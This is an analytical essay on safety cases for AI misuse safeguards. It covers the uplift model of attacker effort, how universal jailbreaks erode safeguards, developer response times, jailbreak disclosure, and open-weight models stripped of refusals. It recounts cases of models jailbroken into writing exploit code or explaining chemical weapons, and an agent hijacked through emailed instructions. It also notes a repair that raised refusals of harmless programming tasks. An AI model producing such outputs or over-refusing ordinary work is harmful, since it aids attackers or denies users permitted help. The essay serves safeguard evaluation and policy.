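In this equation, r is a number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is random because some people are faster than others. The equation means that a novice facing safeguards makes the same progress as one without them, but later.

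Suppose a novice makes three requests per day of work, and getting each one past the safeguards adds a third of a day. Sixty days of work then takes 120 days. The table uses invented chances of success for people who will spend 30, 60 or 120 days.

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | 20% | 2% | 0% |
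| 120 days | 10% | 16% | 2% |
| Average | | 2% | 0.2% |

With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.4 without safeguards and 0.04 with them. The developer is responsible only for the difference the assistant makes:

U = R_post − R_none

If the average chance of success without the assistant is 0.05%, there would be 0.01 successes a year anyway, so the assistant adds 0.03. If each success kills 1,000 people, the uplift U is 30 deaths a year.

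The paper's definitions require R_none to use p_none, but equation 2 has p_pre instead, which must be a misprint. With p_pre, the example would give an uplift of −360 deaths a year, meaning that releasing a safeguarded assistant would save lives compared with releasing nothing.

The uplift model replaces the safeguard's failure rate with the effort needed to evade it. It also includes an estimate of how many people would spend that effort, which effort ratings lack. The result depends heavily on this estimate. In the table, all of the remaining risk comes from the 10% of attempts that continue for 120 days. If the true share were 20%, the risk with safeguards would double, and no red-team result could reveal the mistake.

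### Three policies and a sudden failure

Clymer and colleagues don't expect the first estimate to last. Their developer follows three policies:

- test the model and its safeguards before release, and release the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold
- keep testing after release, with red teamers who may work for months, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets
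- if a test predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, correct the problem within one month, by restricting access if nothing else works

The forecast therefore has to hold for only about a month at a time, which is much easier than predicting a year of failures. The month is arbitrary, and Clymer and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for the time a developer conservatively expects to need.

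To check whether a month would be fast enough, they simulated a release in which novices start attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold and eventually leveled off. The parameters were illustrative, so three months is not an estimate for any real model.

The table's invented numbers show where the delay comes from. Suppose the chance of success rises linearly between the listed values, and a jailbreak appears on day 0. A novice who finishes a 120-day attempt on day 30 has worked 90 days at half speed and 30 at full speed, equivalent to 75 days without safeguards. Across all attempts, the yearly rate of successes rises from 0.04 on day 0 to 0.15 on day 30, 0.26 on day 60, 0.33 on day 90 and 0.4 on day 120. The rate would therefore take three months to reach a threshold of 0.33, the same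 delay as in the published simulation.

A repair on day 30 would keep the rate below the threshold, but people would keep the answers they already had. The rate would stay at 0.15 for another month and would not return to 0.04 until four months after the repair.

The simulation assumes that a model with useless safeguards is as helpful as one without any. The evidence for this is stronger now than when Clymer and colleagues published. In a May 2025 report on its own safeguards, Anthropic stated that even successful jailbreaks can substantially degrade a model's capabilities. But a year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supported the assumption. The assumption is safe either way, because it can only overstate the danger.

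The assumption about three answers a day is riskier. A 120-day attempt involves 360 requests, and someone with a universal jailbreak could use a script to send them all in one night and save the answers. Repairing the jailbreak a month later would not slow that person down. But novices may not know in advance what they will need to ask, since many questions arise only when something goes wrong, and 360 dangerous requests in one night are easier to notice than three a day. Still, whether a repair within a month is fast enough depends on this assumption.

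### The number of attempts

The uplift model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time, and the simulation assumes that a published jailbreak changes neither their number nor their timing. In the example, 20 attempts a year with a 0.2% chance of success give 0.04 expected successes. If a jailbreak raises the chance to 2%, the simulation includes the resulting increase to 0.4. If news of the jailbreak also triples the number of attempts, which the simulation leaves out, there are 1.2 expected successes a year, 30 times as many as before the jailbreak.

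So the argument, which was supposed to rest on effort, also depends on an estimate of how often attackers try. Attackers can change this attempt rate as well as the failure rate, and new jailbreaks and better models both tend to raise it. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case by UK AISI, where three of the safety case's authors work, predicts that more people will try to evade safeguards during a model's deployment.

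More attempts also shorten the warning time, which falls from three months to two if attempts triple on the day the jailbreak appears. The newcomers start from nothing, and the first with any chance of success finish on day 60, when the yearly rate jumps from 0.26 to 0.42 and crosses the threshold. A one-month response would still be in time for the newcomers, but not for people who had already done most of the work, either before a refusal stopped them or with a weaker model. Someone who needs only two more weeks of help will finish before the month is over.

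Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. For the number of attempts, this means choosing a figure above the real one. With 60 attempts a year, the example gives 0.12 successes with working safeguards and 1.2 without. However, the red team's results don't support choosing 60 over 600. Clymer and colleagues also warn that estimates can be so conservative that they raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

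A more useful figure may be the number of attempts at which the argument fails. In the example, working safeguards keep the risk below 0.33 as long as there are fewer than 165 attempts a year, about eight times the assumed number. Once the jailbreak is out, the limit is below 17, so even the assumed 20 attempts are too many. A developer who doesn't know whether there are 20 or 60 attempts a year could still be fairly confident that there are fewer than 165, and would know that the argument depends on a quick repair.

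R_post and R_none also use the same number of attempts, so the model leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis and Papadatos, 2025) instead presents nine models of cyberattacks, each of which includes estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. This makes the assumption about attempts explicit, so other experts can dispute it, though someone still has to supply the numbers.

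### Less time than the attacker needs

Like a safe, the safeguards only have to hold until somebody responds. For an AI model, the condition is

time to detect a jailbreak + time to respond < time the attacker still needs

Shah and colleagues similarly define monitoring as detecting an attempt and then responding so that the attacker can't use the access to cause severe harm. A faster response can therefore compensate for a weaker safeguard, up to a point.

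The developer starts responding only when a test predicts trouble, so if the risk takes three months to cross the threshold and the response takes one, the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. That should be enough for a jailbreak that is widely shared on social media. It may be far too little for one that a small group keeps secret, given that secret attacks on software flaws in Bilge and Dumitras's study lasted 312 days on average. A secret jailbreak helps fewer people, so the expected harm is lower than in the simulation, but the jailbreak can stay in use for much longer.

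Attackers who have to experiment may reveal themselves sooner. After months of joint testing in 2025, UK AISI judged that developing a universal attack on OpenAI's biological safeguards would trigger many warnings. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), monitoring would therefore probably flag such an attacker and eventually lead to a ban. OpenAI could then detect the attacker before the jailbreak works. The warnings don't help against someone who buys a finished jailbreak or develops one on another company's model.

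The main weakness of Clymer and colleagues' approach, which they acknowledge, is its handling of fast threats. They had in mind harms that take days or weeks of interaction with the assistant. If a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month is too slow, and they leave this case as an open question. They also think the argument is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause harm.

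If one answer gives an attacker all the help they need, any response will come too late. Only the start of the red team's curve, the time needed to get one request through, still matters, and a published jailbreak cuts that time to minutes. The developer must then rely again on the safeguard never failing publicly.

Some cyberattacks may be close to this case, since AI agents can already carry out long simulated attacks on their own. A developer then needs protections that work before the attack starts. It could give dangerous capabilities only to vetted users, as Shah and colleagues propose, or let a classifier cut off suspicious sessions without waiting for human review.

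Clymer and colleagues also point out that when there are many routes to a harm, it is hard to write a set of requests that represents them all. They suggest testing the requests that should be easiest to get answered, such as a request for malware that closely resembles ordinary software, and arguing that anyone who fails at those will fail at the rest. They describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution when the conclusion depends on its details.

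### How quickly developers respond

Detection and response times are easier to calibrate than failure rates. A developer controls most of the response, sees each result within days or weeks, and can stage drills, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. If it repaired 20 out of 20 reported jailbreaks within a month, the 95% upper bound on its chance of taking longer than a month next time would be 14%. This assumes that the next jailbreak is no harder to repair than the last 20, and attackers might look for a harder one.

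Government advice so far has mostly been about setting up the process. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, asks developers to describe their "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time, and to plan regular reassessments as new jailbreaks appear. In *From bugs to bypasses*, from September 2025, UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) consider how to adapt the methods that software companies use to handle reported flaws.

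Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies advise developers to define what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer. Their open questions include how to repair reported weaknesses and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

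The known repair times come from a few cases. In July 2025 the US government's CAISI combined two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Townsend reports that researchers told OpenAI on June 4, 2026 about AgentForger, a flaw that let an attacker email instructions to a hidden AI agent, and that OpenAI fixed it four days later.

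These were partly or wholly faults in a product's design, which engineers can often remove for good. Fixing a jailbreak can require retraining a classifier. UK AISI's reports to OpenAI in 2025 led to both kinds of repair. OpenAI handled more than a dozen reports over about three months, but did not publish how long each one took.

The best-documented jailbreak case involves Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended access for everyone that evening (Willison, 2026). It restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99%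 of cases.

A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model within a day, and this one had a repair in use within 19 days of doing so. Neither figure is a clean measurement, because the suspension followed a government order rather than the developer's own policy, and the 19 days included talks with the government. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. The repair also led to more frequent rejections of harmless programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

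Fable 5 also shows that arguments about severity can cause long delays. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and its tests later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. CNAS recommends a standing government process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, assess it and match the response to the risk. Without an agreed severity scale, a one-month deadline is hard to enforce because the developer and the government may disagree about whether the month has begun.

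Reports may also never reach the right people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that its model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Smaller companies often lack a route too. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

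Where developers do accept reports, confidentiality agreements often keep the results secret. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programs for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction restrict what participants may disclose, even after the company fixes the flaw. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open and lets researchers tell other companies.

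Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports, alert every affected developer at once, and publish how long each model's developer takes to repair jailbreaks. Checking a promise to respond within a month would require those repair times. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds that reports should state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, which would let a developer check whether a repair had reduced that rate. *Mind the Gap* (2024), however, argues that adapting existing reporting processes from software security to AI is bound to fail, partly because it is unclear who owns a vulnerability in an AI system.

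Even a fast repair meets the condition only if it restores the effort that attackers need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Blocking one jailbreak may therefore change little. In the uplift model, the response isn't complete until new red-team tests show that E(r) is back to its old level.

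### When to reopen the argument

A developer can decide in advance which events would make it recalculate the risk, instead of waiting for the next scheduled review. UK AISI's summary of the safety case mentions new jailbreaks, new routes to harm, and steps that become easier for reasons unrelated to AI. Elsewhere, UK AISI lists outside developments that could justify retesting a model, including new software for running AI agents and new ways to get around safeguards.

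Each of these corresponds to a term in the uplift model. A new jailbreak lowers E(r), and better agent software may raise p_pre. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper, p_none rises as well. Signs such as a sudden increase in banned accounts may mean that the number of attempts has risen, though better detection could also explain them.

A fall in black-market prices can also be a trigger. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys jailbreaks once the price drops below what a novice might pay, so a $20,000 offer would count as a trigger.

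Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks shows why a trigger needs a date as well as a score. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The last score is zero if the technique took months of specialist work or a trusted person is keeping it confidential, and it reaches the maximum once the technique is public. A developer who gave a secret jailbreak a low score should therefore rescore it the day it leaks.

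A jailbreak's score can also fall because other tools gain the same ability. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behavior scores zero. This scoring is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can mislead as a measure of danger, because the score also falls when a rival releases an equally dangerous model with no safeguards.

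### Models that nobody can withdraw

Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to models that a developer hosts. The developer of an open-weight model can test it before release, as the first policy requires, and can keep testing downloaded copies. But the developer cannot follow the third policy, because nobody can patch or withdraw those copies. The response time is therefore infinite, which is too long however slowly attackers work.

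People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of security flaws, pointed out that programs for handling reports now have to account for such modified copies, which nobody controls. Once one person shares a copy without refusals, E(r) is close to zero for everyone who downloads it. In the example, the expected number of successes would rise to 0.4 a year and stay there, or to 1.2 if attempts tripled.

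A cautious developer would have to assume p_pre from the first day, and release the weights only if the risk without safeguards was already below the threshold. The estimate would also have to cover every later year in which people could combine the model with better tools, rather than just the next month. The developer could then argue only that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, or that society can withstand it. Clymer and colleagues leave the second argument out of their safety case, but explain that measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure would fit into the same formula, because they would lower D or the chance of success.

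Open-weight models also affect the safety cases of hosted ones. The baseline R_none excludes the developer's assistant but includes everyone else's. If a new open-weight model gives novices nearly as much help, R_none rises and the hosted assistant's uplift shrinks toward zero, even though more attempts succeed overall. Anthropic made this kind of argument about Fable 5 when it found that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, an earlier relative of the open-weight Kimi K3.
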